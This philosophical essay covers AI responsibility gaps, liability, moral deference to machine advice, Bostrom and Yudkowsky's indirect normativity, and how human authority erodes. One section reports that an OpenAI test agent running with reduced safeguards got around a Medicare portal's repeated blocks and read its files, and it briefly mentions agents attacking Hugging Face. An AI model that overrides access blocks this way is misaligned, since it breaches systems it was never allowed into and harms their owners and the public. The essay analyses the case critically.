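Giving machines assets could also shield their suppliers and operators from liability. The supplier might place each warning system in a separate company with $100,000 in the bank. If a system caused $5 million of harm, its company would go bankrupt and the victims would recover 2% of their loss. The case for giving a machine its own fund is stronger when there is no one else to hold liable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of agents that run with no human operator, so searching for a responsible owner may be futile. The flood town has a supplier and a council, and requiring them to insure the system would raise the same money with less risk of evasion.

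### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in what they make, but a machine that learns may act in ways its maker could not foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* summarises him as saying that society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists knowledge, control and causal connection among the usual criteria for responsibility, and the maker of a learning machine may meet only the criterion of causal connection.

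Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers had warned that it would make its own choices, the officer who launched it never ordered the attack, and nobody can punish the aircraft. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons was wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and nobody could fairly be blamed for these.

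*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that designers are responsible for how they build a system, deployers for where they put it and operators for checking it, so using AI concentrates human responsibility instead of diluting it. Much of this is persuasive. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open can't foresee whom the tiger will attack, but he is still responsible because he can foresee that it might attack someone. Similarly, developers who value a machine because it finds solutions they had not thought of know that some of those solutions may be harmful.

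It doesn't cover every case, though. Suppose the warning system sent a bus across an icy bridge even though everyone had tested, monitored and maintained it as well as anyone could ask, so nobody was at fault. The same is true of many accidents with ordinary machines, and people don't usually say that a burst tyre has left a gap in responsibility. A warning system seems different because it appears to have made a choice we would have blamed a human dispatcher for. Those who think the gap is serious believe the victims are missing something they are owed, while sceptics think this was simply an accident.

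Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, others can't legitimately blame anyone. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain the decision to others. In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from public bodies. An active responsibility gap arises before the harm, when nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the same four gaps to examine teams of people and robot swarms in disasters.

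These four gaps need different remedies. A system that shows the reasons for its output helps with moral accountability, and open hearings help with public accountability. Assigning an engineer to inspect the gauge each week, with the power to shut the system down, helps with active responsibility. Even if all three remedies worked, there could still be nobody to blame for the icy bridge. An insurance fund could pay every victim in full without closing any of the four gaps.

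Committees can produce responsibility gaps without any machine. Suppose three councillors agree to evacuate a town if the levee is weak and the rain will be heavy. One believes both, the second believes only that the levee is weak, and the third believes only that the rain will be heavy. Each claim wins by two votes to one, so the town evacuates, although two of the three councillors would have decided against it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that, in settings like this one, a procedure that leaves no gap and does not fragment responsibility (roughly, by making different people responsible for different parts of the result) must let one person determine the group's decision. Requiring a single identifiable owner for every public decision could give that owner a lot of power.

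### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time.

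Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, but that the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the defence minister said the portal held only aggregate data.

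The agent caused the breach, but people had made it possible. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had a portal with a security flaw. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", but unintended actions can still result from carelessness.

The delay in reporting the breach was a human failure. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, and they used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to Information Age, the agency's staff first noticed the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

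On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for the company at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he began with an apology and that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. By the company's account, nobody there had decided to enter the portal, but Kwon could explain much of the company's response. He said it had waited because it wanted more facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the matter as technical and had looked for technical counterparts.

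Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This is a serious weakness in the kind of answerability he offered, since Parliament could question him only because his company had chosen to report itself. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such breaches.

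No patient is known to have lost anything. The immediate burden fell on Services Australia's security staff, who spent days and at least one night confirming and closing the security hole, and on the public that pays them. OpenAI was also spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing possible incidents worldwide, and had notified over 100 organisations.

Liability remains unsettled. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Australian law prohibits computer intrusion and that the government asked a task force to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. In November the government announced a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. It also accepted a recommendation to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that this would apply if a developer's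 model engages in harmful conduct and the developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". A prosecutor would have to show that the company had taken too little care, but not that anyone intended the break-in. That would close much of the culpability gap in cases like this one, though not where a company had been careful.

In the United States, California is trying an older legal route. In November it sued OpenAI over an attack in July by the company's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants the company to give up any profits from the practices that the state says created the risk. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has faced the same problem. If so, singling out OpenAI may be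 unfair, but that would not remove responsibility for the problem.

### Taking responsibility

Some philosophers think that people can close a responsibility gap by taking responsibility themselves. In 2012, David Enoch distinguished being responsible from taking responsibility. A father whose small son breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but he would be wrong to say that it had nothing to do with him. Enoch thinks that people sometimes have a duty to take responsibility for things at the edge of their agency, and that they become responsible by doing so.

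Maximilian Kiener applied a similar idea to AI in 2022. He thinks people can make themselves answerable for harm a machine causes, even after it has happened, by using a normative power like the power to consent. He rejects an earlier proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, under which a military commander would agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Kiener's version is more plausible, because a commander can promise to explain and make amends, but her promise can't make her guilty of something that wasn't her fault.

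Kwon's apology partly fits Kiener's account. He took on the duty to explain a break-in he had not ordered, and he described changes to prevent another. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had let it alert the state of New South Wales to a different hack within 48 hours. An apology from someone with no power to change the tests would have been worth much less, since a company could hire an executive just to apologise.

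People who answer for consequences voluntarily can also choose which ones to answer for and when to stop, so Parliament gets more from a witness who is required to return.

### When nobody has to choose

John Danaher argued in 2022 that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument starts from tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important and no answer gets the balance exactly right. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. The doctor can persuade herself that the choice isn't tragic, pass it to a colleague, or make it and live with it. Self-deception leads to worse choices, and whoever makes the decision, the doctor or her colleague, has to bear the distress.

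Delegating a decision to a machine creates less of a burden than delegating it to a person, because a machine feels no distress when a patient dies. Danaher points out that a hospital gets this benefit only if nobody has to take the blame in the machine's place. Holding a doctor responsible for each of the machine's choices would bring the burden back.

Danaher's argument holds only in a weaker form, because somebody still had to tell the machine how to choose. If the hospital's ethics committee decided to favour the patient with more years to live, the committee made the tragic choice. But it did so months earlier and with no particular patients in mind, which is surely easier than choosing between two actual people on the spot. The machine would relieve the doctor of the choice while leaving the committee answerable for the rule.

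Another reply is that the distress can lead to improvements. A doctor who has had to let a patient die may press the hospital to buy more ventilators. If a machine handles every shortage quietly, managers may find the shortage easier to tolerate. Publishing a count of the patients denied ventilators could replace some of that pressure, but managers can ignore a published count more easily than an angry doctor.

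Danaher's argument also applies only to choices that really are tragic. The engineer who signed off a broken gauge faced no dilemma. An institution that wants to avoid blame has an incentive to describe its mistakes as tragedies, so someone outside it should judge which of its choices were tragic.

### Blame for the nearest person

Philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has documented how blame for a complex automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. In 2019 she called this person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over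 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving confused pilots in control. Discussion afterwards focused more on the pilots' errors than on how years of automation had left them unprepared.

Legal blame can fall unevenly on a company and the person supervising its system. In Arizona in 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the vehicle's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

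Vasquez was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But her employer had assigned her to watch a machine that rarely needed intervention, a task people are known to do badly, and had removed a safeguard that did not depend on her attention. Elish's cases show that having a person oversee a system can give people someone to blame while doing little to prevent the harm, though there are too few of them to show how often blame is misplaced.

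The flood town's mayor could end up in the same position. If she must press a button before each evacuation order goes out, her name is on every order, including those caused by a stuck gauge she could not check. The engineer and the supplier might be content to let her answer for them.

### Owning a decision one cannot check

Philosophers since Aristotle have held that responsibility for an action normally requires control and knowledge. The mayor has control only if she has enough time to think and can refuse to send the order without losing her job. Knowledge is more of a problem, because the system bases its forecast of a 71% chance of a flood on thousands of readings that she could not interpret in a month, let alone before dawn.

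But people often take responsibility for decisions when they can't assess the reasoning behind them. A mayor who trusted the hydrologist's 8% could not have checked the hydrology. She could know how accurate the forecast office had been, whether that night resembled the ones in its record, and what the consequences of each kind of mistake would be. If she knows the same things about a machine, she can answer for the decision to rely on its forecast, although whoever built and tested the system is responsible for the forecast itself. If the supplier won't show her the system's record, she can fairly answer only for having trusted the system without seeing it.

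This also changes what the mayor should have to justify. If the town follows the 5% threshold and evacuates whenever the forecast is 8%, about 92 of every 100 evacuations will prove unnecessary, yet every one of those orders may have been right. At the public meeting, she should defend the threshold and her reliance on the system, but she shouldn't have to apologise because the river stayed low. A court or an angry crowd may still blame her for the outcome, which gives her a reason to choose the option that will be easier to defend afterwards, even when another is better on the night.

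Juliette Kayyem wants human judgement and responsibility to take over from prediction at the point of decision. At the June 2026 panel that Harvard Kennedy School reported, she compared disaster response to autonomous weapons. In both, she wants a person to remain responsible before anyone carries out a consequential decision. That is reasonable for actions that are hard to reverse, and some laws already require a person to decide. But a process can meet her requirement for responsibility without meeting her requirement for judgement at the point of decision. If the council studies the system's record, sets the threshold and lets the orders go out automatically, people are responsible for what happens, though nobody exercises judgement when each order is issued.

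Kayyem's measure of success suggests how to choose between the arrangements. She told the panel that disaster managers should judge themselves by the harm they avoid, so 4,000 deaths where there might have been 100,000 counts as doing better. Suppose that waiting for the mayor's approval delays each order by twenty minutes, and that over ten years the delays cause four deaths in real floods while her refusals prevent one death on the buses. By that measure, the town should let the orders go out without her and question the council about the threshold instead. She should keep the power to approve orders if her refusals prevented six deaths rather than one.

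## Whether a machine could know the good better than people do

The town can decide who should send its evacuation orders by counting deaths only if deaths are all that matters. The nursing home resident who wanted to stay in her room even if the river flooded would have disagreed that they are. Deciding whether a wish like hers counts is part of defining the good, and many people who would gladly let a machine forecast floods think no machine could make that decision.

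A machine might know the good better than people do, whether or not the good depends on human attitudes. If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them, a better reasoner might discover more of them. If the good depends in some way on human attitudes, a machine might model those attitudes, since they are facts about people. Neither case guarantees people an advantage, but what is left for people to do differs between them.

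### Three theories of the good

Moral realists think that moral claims can be true regardless of anyone's opinion. If they are right, the council can't make it true that the resident's wish counts. Its view on the matter may be mistaken, and a machine's might be mistaken less often.

Realism doesn't explain how the machine would find out what is right, though, since no instrument measures wrongness. People usually test general principles against their reactions to particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, a method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A machine could consider far more cases at once than a person can, and unlike someone with a house on the lowest street, it has no property to protect. But its cases would come from human reactions. If those reactions are systematically wrong, as many people's once were about slavery, the machine starts with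 the same mistake. It might still find that those reactions conflict with people's other beliefs, which is how many critics of slavery argued against it.

Constructivists think that moral truths are the conclusions people would reach by the right procedure, such as looking for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. If moral truth depends only on what people would conclude, a machine might work it out without them. But if people must actually go through the procedure, there is no moral truth for the machine to know until they have finished, so it could inform the residents' discussion but not replace it.

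On a simple subjectivist view, what is good for the resident depends on her own attitudes. A machine could try to predict these, but it would face all the difficulties of preference learning. The resident can be wrong about them too. She may be sure that she would hate the new home and then settle in within a week, so a machine might know better than she does what she would be glad of. But if her attitudes change, what is good for her changes too, and the machine has to revise its predictions.

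Some philosophers think that no moral claim is true. If they are right, neither people nor machines could know what is good, but the town would still have to choose.

### No river to check against

People can check a forecaster's predictions against whether the river floods, but no later event will show whether a machine's judgement that the resident's wish should outweigh a one-in-forty risk to her life was right. The town could learn that people who stayed in their rooms were happier, but that supports the judgement only if happiness is what matters. So a machine could be morally wiser than anyone in the town without anyone being able to show it.

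Many moral disagreements depend partly on factual questions that outcomes can settle, such as whether frail people die sooner after a sudden move. People could come to trust a machine on those questions by comparing its predictions with what happens. For the other questions, there is no outcome to check the machine's answers against, so people need another way to check them.

Consistency is the easiest substitute to measure. If a machine's verdict changes when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, even if we can't tell which. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study that found this kind of inconsistency in language models. Unlike people, the models had a yes–no bias, so their advice could depend on whether "yes" meant acting or not acting. They were also biased towards doing nothing, as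 people are, but more strongly. Passing such a test proves little, though, because a machine that counted only deaths would be perfectly consistent and would ignore the resident's wish every time.

Agreement with experts has a different weakness, which is that ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, she rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then said which response was right, and the program looked for a rule that explained all her answers. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

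Agreement with even a unanimous panel of experts could not show that a machine was better than they were. Suppose the experts are right about 90 cases in 100. A machine that copies them, mistakes included, agrees with them every time, while a machine that is right about all 100 agrees with them only 90 times. Scoring machines by agreement would therefore rank the better one lower. Forecasting avoids this problem because we can check the experts' forecasts against the river's actual level.

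The remaining substitute is endorsement after reflection: people hear the machine's reasons, think them over and decide whether they agree. This is closer to how people judge one another's moral views, and it lets a machine change the experts' minds. But people may agree because the machine is persuasive or because it tells them what they already think. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that training models to match users' beliefs has led to sycophancy, where they produce appealing answers over truthful ones. Reflection can also start from mistaken moral beliefs, so a slave owner who thought hard about his duties might have ended up with a more coherent defence of slavery.

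Researchers could partly test whether a machine can know the good better than people do by training one only on writing from before 1700 and seeing whether it came to condemn slavery. That would be impressive, but the researchers would be marking its answers by present opinion, so the test would reward the wrong answer on any question where present opinion is wrong.

### How people rate machine advice

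Researchers have mostly studied an easier question, whether people think machine advice is good. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a university student the other. The researchers had not yet told participants that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed.

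Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, and found no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Their preference was typically modest. On a scale where 10 meant preferring the machine in every pair and 0 meant no overall preference, the median was 3 for intelligence, 2 for agreement and 1 for virtue. After learning that a machine had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants correctly identified it more than half the time.

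The human answers were the best from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course, which is not strong competition. The acts were also mostly easy to judge, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4's passages were somewhat longer, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes their apparent superiority to style.

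Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Scientific American reports that 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. However, some of the columns may have been in the model's training data.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided that problem by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave the model a sample of Appiah's writing, so that style would matter less. In a pilot study, people who didn't know which advice was whose found GPT-4's more useful in 57% of comparisons. The academics and clergy in the pilot chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made comparisons, so that result could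 easily be chance. The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups.

| What participants saw | How often they chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources named | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources hidden | 53.7% |

The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that reading the advice overcame some of people's reluctance. But the change of question may explain part of it, because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. Comparing the other two groups is more reliable because they answered the same question, and it shows that people thought less of the same advice when they knew a machine had written it.

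Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar prejudice using much older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Overall, people agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. But on the most disturbing dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed with the models' answers more than with other people's.

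None of these ratings shows that the advice was correct, because neither the participants nor the researchers had correct answers to compare it with. A fluent, confident letter advising the nursing home to move everyone could easily score higher than a hesitant one that was right about letting some residents stay. Maximilian Maier, who worked on the study of yes–no bias, told PsyPost that people's high ratings of machine advice do not mean that it is sounder.

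People may not even be rating the reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 663 people everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to generous, then answered again after a chatbot recommended the selfish option.

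Some people read good reasons for the recommendation, some read only a restatement of the dilemma, and some read nonsense about sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. The recommendation with only a restatement moved people about 7 points towards selfishness, and giving good reasons did not significantly increase that shift. People who read the nonsense moved about 7 points the other way. In an earlier experiment with 490 people, the chatbot first gave some users absurd advice on other problems, such as daily interpretive dance for a team that wasn't doing its share of the work. Those users rated it less trustworthy but followed its moral advice just as much.

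Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, go along with it. The participants had little at stake and little reason to think hard, so people facing a real decision may take more care. But if they don't, their endorsement of a machine's moral views is weak evidence that those views are right.

### Why not take its word?

Moral deference means accepting a moral claim on someone else's word, without grasping the reasons for it. Landes and colleagues find it worrying, as do most philosophers who write about it. People accept a physicist's word that matter has more than four phases, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a priest said so. Philosophers call moral deference "pure" when the person deferring isn't just relying on the other's greater knowledge of the relevant facts. A mayor who takes a doctor's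 word that a night on a bus will kill frail people is relying on medical knowledge. If she also takes the doctor's word that their safety matters more than their wishes, she is deferring on a moral question.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath asked in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) why it should seem wrong to defer to someone else's moral judgement. This is especially puzzling for moral realists, because if there are moral facts and some people know them better, taking their word should be as sensible as taking a physicist's word on physics.

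Alison Hills argues that we should want more than true moral beliefs. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys several explanations of what might be wrong with deferring on moral questions, including that it damages one's character and that one should seek moral understanding instead. For Hills, moral understanding is the ability to give and follow moral explanations and to draw one's own conclusions. If a machine tells the mayor that the resident's wish should count, she has a true belief at best. She may still be unable to explain it to the council, or to work out whether the wish of a resident with dementia counts in the same way. Telling her the answer can't give her those abilities, just as telling a student that her last French sentence was correct can't make her fluent.

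That is a good reason to want understanding, but a weaker reason to reject the machine's answer. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) points out that accepting reliable testimony does not take away any understanding the mayor already has, and may protect it by removing doubts that would have misled her. She can accept the machine's answer now and work out the reasons later, though it would be a mistake to settle for the answer alone.

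*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain understanding from testimony when speaker and listener work at it together. A machine that could keep explaining for as long as the listener needed might be good at this.

Paulina Sliwa rejects Hills's account of understanding. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much. A nurse who has sat with many dying people may know what to do for one of them without being able to explain it well. Sliwa's account can credit the nurse with moral understanding, but it also makes a machine's fluent explanations weaker evidence that the machine has it.

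McGrath's own explanation concerns action. Suppose a man visits his sick mother because a machine told him he ought to. He has done the right thing, but not for the reason that makes it right, which is that she is lonely. In *Skepticism about pure moral deference*, McGrath defends this explanation against two attempts to dissolve the puzzle. Sliwa argued in 2012 that deference looks bad only because philosophers chose bad examples, and Williamson argued in 2025 that the discomfort reflects a local cultural taste for autonomy. McGrath thinks her explanation also handles cases of artificial moral advisers better than accounts based on authenticity do.

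McGrath has identified a real loss, but the effects on other people may matter more than the man's motives. In *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues roughly that someone who may be about to wrong others should reduce that risk, and that deferring to a person who is more likely to be right reduces it. Refusing to defer would put one's own moral achievement ahead of the people one might harm. The man's mother would presumably prefer a visit for the wrong reason to no visit.

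*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that deferring on moral questions looks suspicious because deferring to a peer looks suspicious, where a peer is someone no better placed than oneself to know the answer. If this is right, the suspicion should disappear when the adviser, whether a person or a machine, really is better placed. But it is hard to tell whether an adviser is better placed, because there is no outcome to check moral answers against.

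### An adviser with an excellent record

Suppose a woman has asked a machine for advice on thirty hard moral decisions. Each time, she doubted the advice at first but agreed after working through the reasons. The thirty-first time, its advice is to report her brother to the police because his firm is misleading its customers about their savings. The reasons involve more considerations than she can keep in mind at once, so she can't follow them. Should she report him?

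Her record of agreement with the machine is weaker evidence than it looks. An adviser that is wrong one time in twenty has about a 21% chance of being right thirty times in a row (0.95³⁰). More importantly, she could follow the machine's reasons in all thirty earlier cases but can't in this one, so this decision is unlike the ones in the record. She also judged each piece of advice after reading the machine's arguments for it. The record would be stronger evidence if she had written down her considered view before hearing the machine's, or if someone had argued the other side as skilfully.

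If she has no firm view of her own and the customers may lose everything, Enoch's argument supports reporting her brother even though she can't see why she should. She would then face the problem that Hills and McGrath describe, since she would be acting on the machine's word and could not explain herself to her brother. That is serious within a family, but it seems less serious than many people losing their savings. The answer changes if she does have a firm view and the machine contradicts it, because her own judgement is then evidence too, and a faulty machine might well produce an argument that nobody can follow.

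Before doing anything irreversible, she could ask for the parts she can check, such as which customers are at risk and when. If those are false, she has a reason to distrust the rest. A mayor in her position would be less free to defer, because the people she decides for can demand reasons.

Some researchers would avoid the problem by changing the machine's role. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view that such advisers should question people's assumptions to help them reflect, instead of acting as arbiters. The laptop experiment partly supports this view, since people adopted the recommendation whether or not it came with reasons. A machine that only asked questions would give them no recommendation to adopt, though its choice of questions could still steer them.

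### What a machine might lack

A more basic objection is that a machine lacks something moral judgement requires, so its record doesn't matter. Joseph Weizenbaum, who separated deciding from choosing, thought that people learn some things only by living as human beings among others who treat them as such. A child learns what comfort is from a parent who holds her. On this view, a computer could store every sentence about comfort and its intelligence would still be alien to human concerns.

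Weizenbaum's argument depends on the premise that nobody can learn what matters for choosing from words alone. Language models are evidence against part of this premise. They have learned from an enormous written record of human lives and can say sensible things about grief, shame and homesickness, whereas his program ELIZA could only turn users' statements about them back into questions. Language models may not know what grief is like, but a machine might not need to know this to judge correctly how much weight to give it. A man can have sound views about maternity leave without ever having been pregnant, though he has felt pain and fatigue and can reason from those. Weizenbaum's claim that machines *ought* not to make such choices doesn't depend on what they can do.

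The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a different distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), between "reckoning" and "judgement". Reckoning is the calculation that computers do, which may be very powerful. Judgement is deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right, knows that her description of a thing is not the thing itself, and takes responsibility for the difference. If a river gauge sticks, for example, a hydrologist with judgement sees that the reading makes no sense and goes to look at the river, while a system that only reckons keeps calculating from the faulty reading.

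Newer systems have narrowed this gap in behaviour. Many now search for evidence, run tests and correct themselves when a result contradicts what they expected. Smith assumes that this isn't enough unless a system also cares how things really are, and better performance can't directly settle whether it does. The agent in the Medicare portal illustrates his view. It treated each block as an obstacle to getting data, whereas a person with judgement would have understood that someone wanted her to stay out. But some people ignore such signs too, and a later system might respect them reliably.

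Anyone who thinks behaviour is what counts will not accept Smith's premise. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends a behavioural test as sufficient for saying that an AI acts morally. Even if that is right, a machine could act morally without knowing the good better than people do. A machine that cares about nothing could also give better moral advice than a person who does care, even if Smith is right.

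Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, bases her objection on practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. People acquire it by making choices, living with them and doing better next time. In *The AI Mirror* (2024) she compares AI systems to mirrors that reflect patterns in what people have already said and done. She holds that wisdom sometimes requires going beyond those patterns, as people did when they first extended rights to those their society had excluded.

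Developers now train many systems by trial and error as well as on human writing, so these systems can find solutions that nobody has written down. But trial-and-error training needs a way to score results, and nobody has one for moral progress. A machine might still produce a new moral argument by combining old ones, as human reformers often have. So Vallor's premise is less secure when applied to moral arguments than when applied to the practice of living by them.

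Her other worry, which would remain even if machines became wise, is that people who hand their hard choices to a machine may lose the ability to make them. That is a reason for people to keep making some moral choices even where a machine would choose better, just as pilots should sometimes land by hand to stay in practice.

### What people would want if they knew more

Two well-known proposals accept that a machine may come to know better than people do, but they still try to tie its aims to human wishes. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should aim at what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where those wishes largely agreed.

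In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred and knows where the diamond is will give him box B. Few people would object, because Fred has a clear aim and is mistaken about a fact. The proposal applies the same idea to aims, where it is much less clear what counts as a mistake.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general approach "indirect normativity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Designers would give a machine a way to find out what is good instead of telling it. Bostrom favours this because he thinks any list of values written today probably contains serious errors, as a list from any earlier century would have.

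Bostrom also considered telling the machine to do what is morally right. That instruction makes sense if moral realists are right, but it could be terrible for people. If the right thing is to create as much pleasure as possible, the machine might turn everything within reach into whatever substance feels the most pleasure, leaving nobody alive. He therefore discussed a compromise in which the machine would do only what is morally permissible and, within that limit, follow people's extrapolated wishes.

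Would people still be defining the good? The machine's answer would depend on the wishes people gave it, but also on how its designers told it to extrapolate from them. If the flood town asked what its 100 residents would want for people who refuse to leave the nursing home, the answer could change with either the residents' wishes or the designers' instructions.

| What the residents know | Would move them anyway | Would let them stay |
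|---|---|---|
| What they know now | 60 | 40 |
| They also know how badly frail people fare after a move | 35 | 65 |
| They also know, in detail, what drowning in a locked ward is like | 55 | 45 |

As the residents learn more, their answer changes and then changes back, so somebody has to decide when they have learned enough. Somebody also has to decide whether vivid detail informs them or merely frightens them. Yudkowsky's rule would probably keep the machine from acting on a question that divides people this much, but somebody must decide how much agreement is enough. The designers would also have to choose whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky's proposal starts from living people, so animals and future generations count only if those people would want them to. The machine could ask the better-informed residents how to settle these questions, but it would first need some way of making them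 better informed.

These choices are value judgements, so whoever makes them helps define the good. The residents also help define it, because the machine works from their wishes. But none of them has actually reached the conclusion the machine attributes to them, just as a predicted vote is not one that anyone has cast. Constructivists who think only the hypothetical result matters will see no loss in that, while those who think people must do the reasoning themselves will regard the machine's conclusion as a proposal.

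The town could treat the machine's answer as a proposal that residents can read, question and reject. Residents would then keep the final say over what counts as good, but they would also keep any errors the extrapolation would have removed. For example, a sixteenth-century town would probably have voted down the answer that its citizens would tolerate every religion if they were better informed.

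## Whether human control stays real when the machine forecasts better

The formal right to reject a machine's proposals gives residents real control only if they read the proposals, understand them well enough to object, and occasionally refuse one. Suppose that for twenty years the flood town's mayor has approved every evacuation order the warning system drafted. She still has the legal power to decide, but anyone who wanted the town to act differently would have a better chance of changing its decisions by contacting the system's supplier than by asking her.

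### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior gives up real authority whenever she approves a proposal without knowing enough to judge it, and the paper's model shows why she may be right to do so.

Suppose the council must choose a flood plan. If it studies the options itself, it finds its own favourite and gets a benefit of B. Otherwise it accepts whatever its adviser proposes. The adviser finds a workable plan with probability e, and the adviser's favourite plan gives the council a share α of the full benefit. Relying on the adviser is therefore worth αeB on average, and studying the options gains the council

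B − αeB = B(1 − αe)

If α is 0.9 and a human adviser finds a workable plan half the time, studying the options gains the council 0.55B. If a machine finds one 95% of the time, studying them gains only 0.145B, so a busy council will study far fewer plans. That is sensible if α is 0.9, but the council can check this only by studying some plans. As the machine gets better at finding workable plans, the council therefore becomes less likely to notice if those plans start to suit somebody else.

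Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and reputation among the things that affect how much real authority a subordinate has. All three are present when a mayor has ten minutes to decide, two other emergencies to handle and a machine with an excellent record. Deferring to human staff would also encourage them to show more initiative. A flood model runs the same way whether or not the mayor reads its output, so deferring to it only saves her time.

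Hill describes a similar shift in software that sorts cases by confidence. A firm can let a system act alone when its confidence is above a cut-off and refer the other cases to a person. The cut-off determines which cases people see, even though it looks like a technical setting. Changing it can therefore shift decision rights in practice while the organisation chart stays the same.

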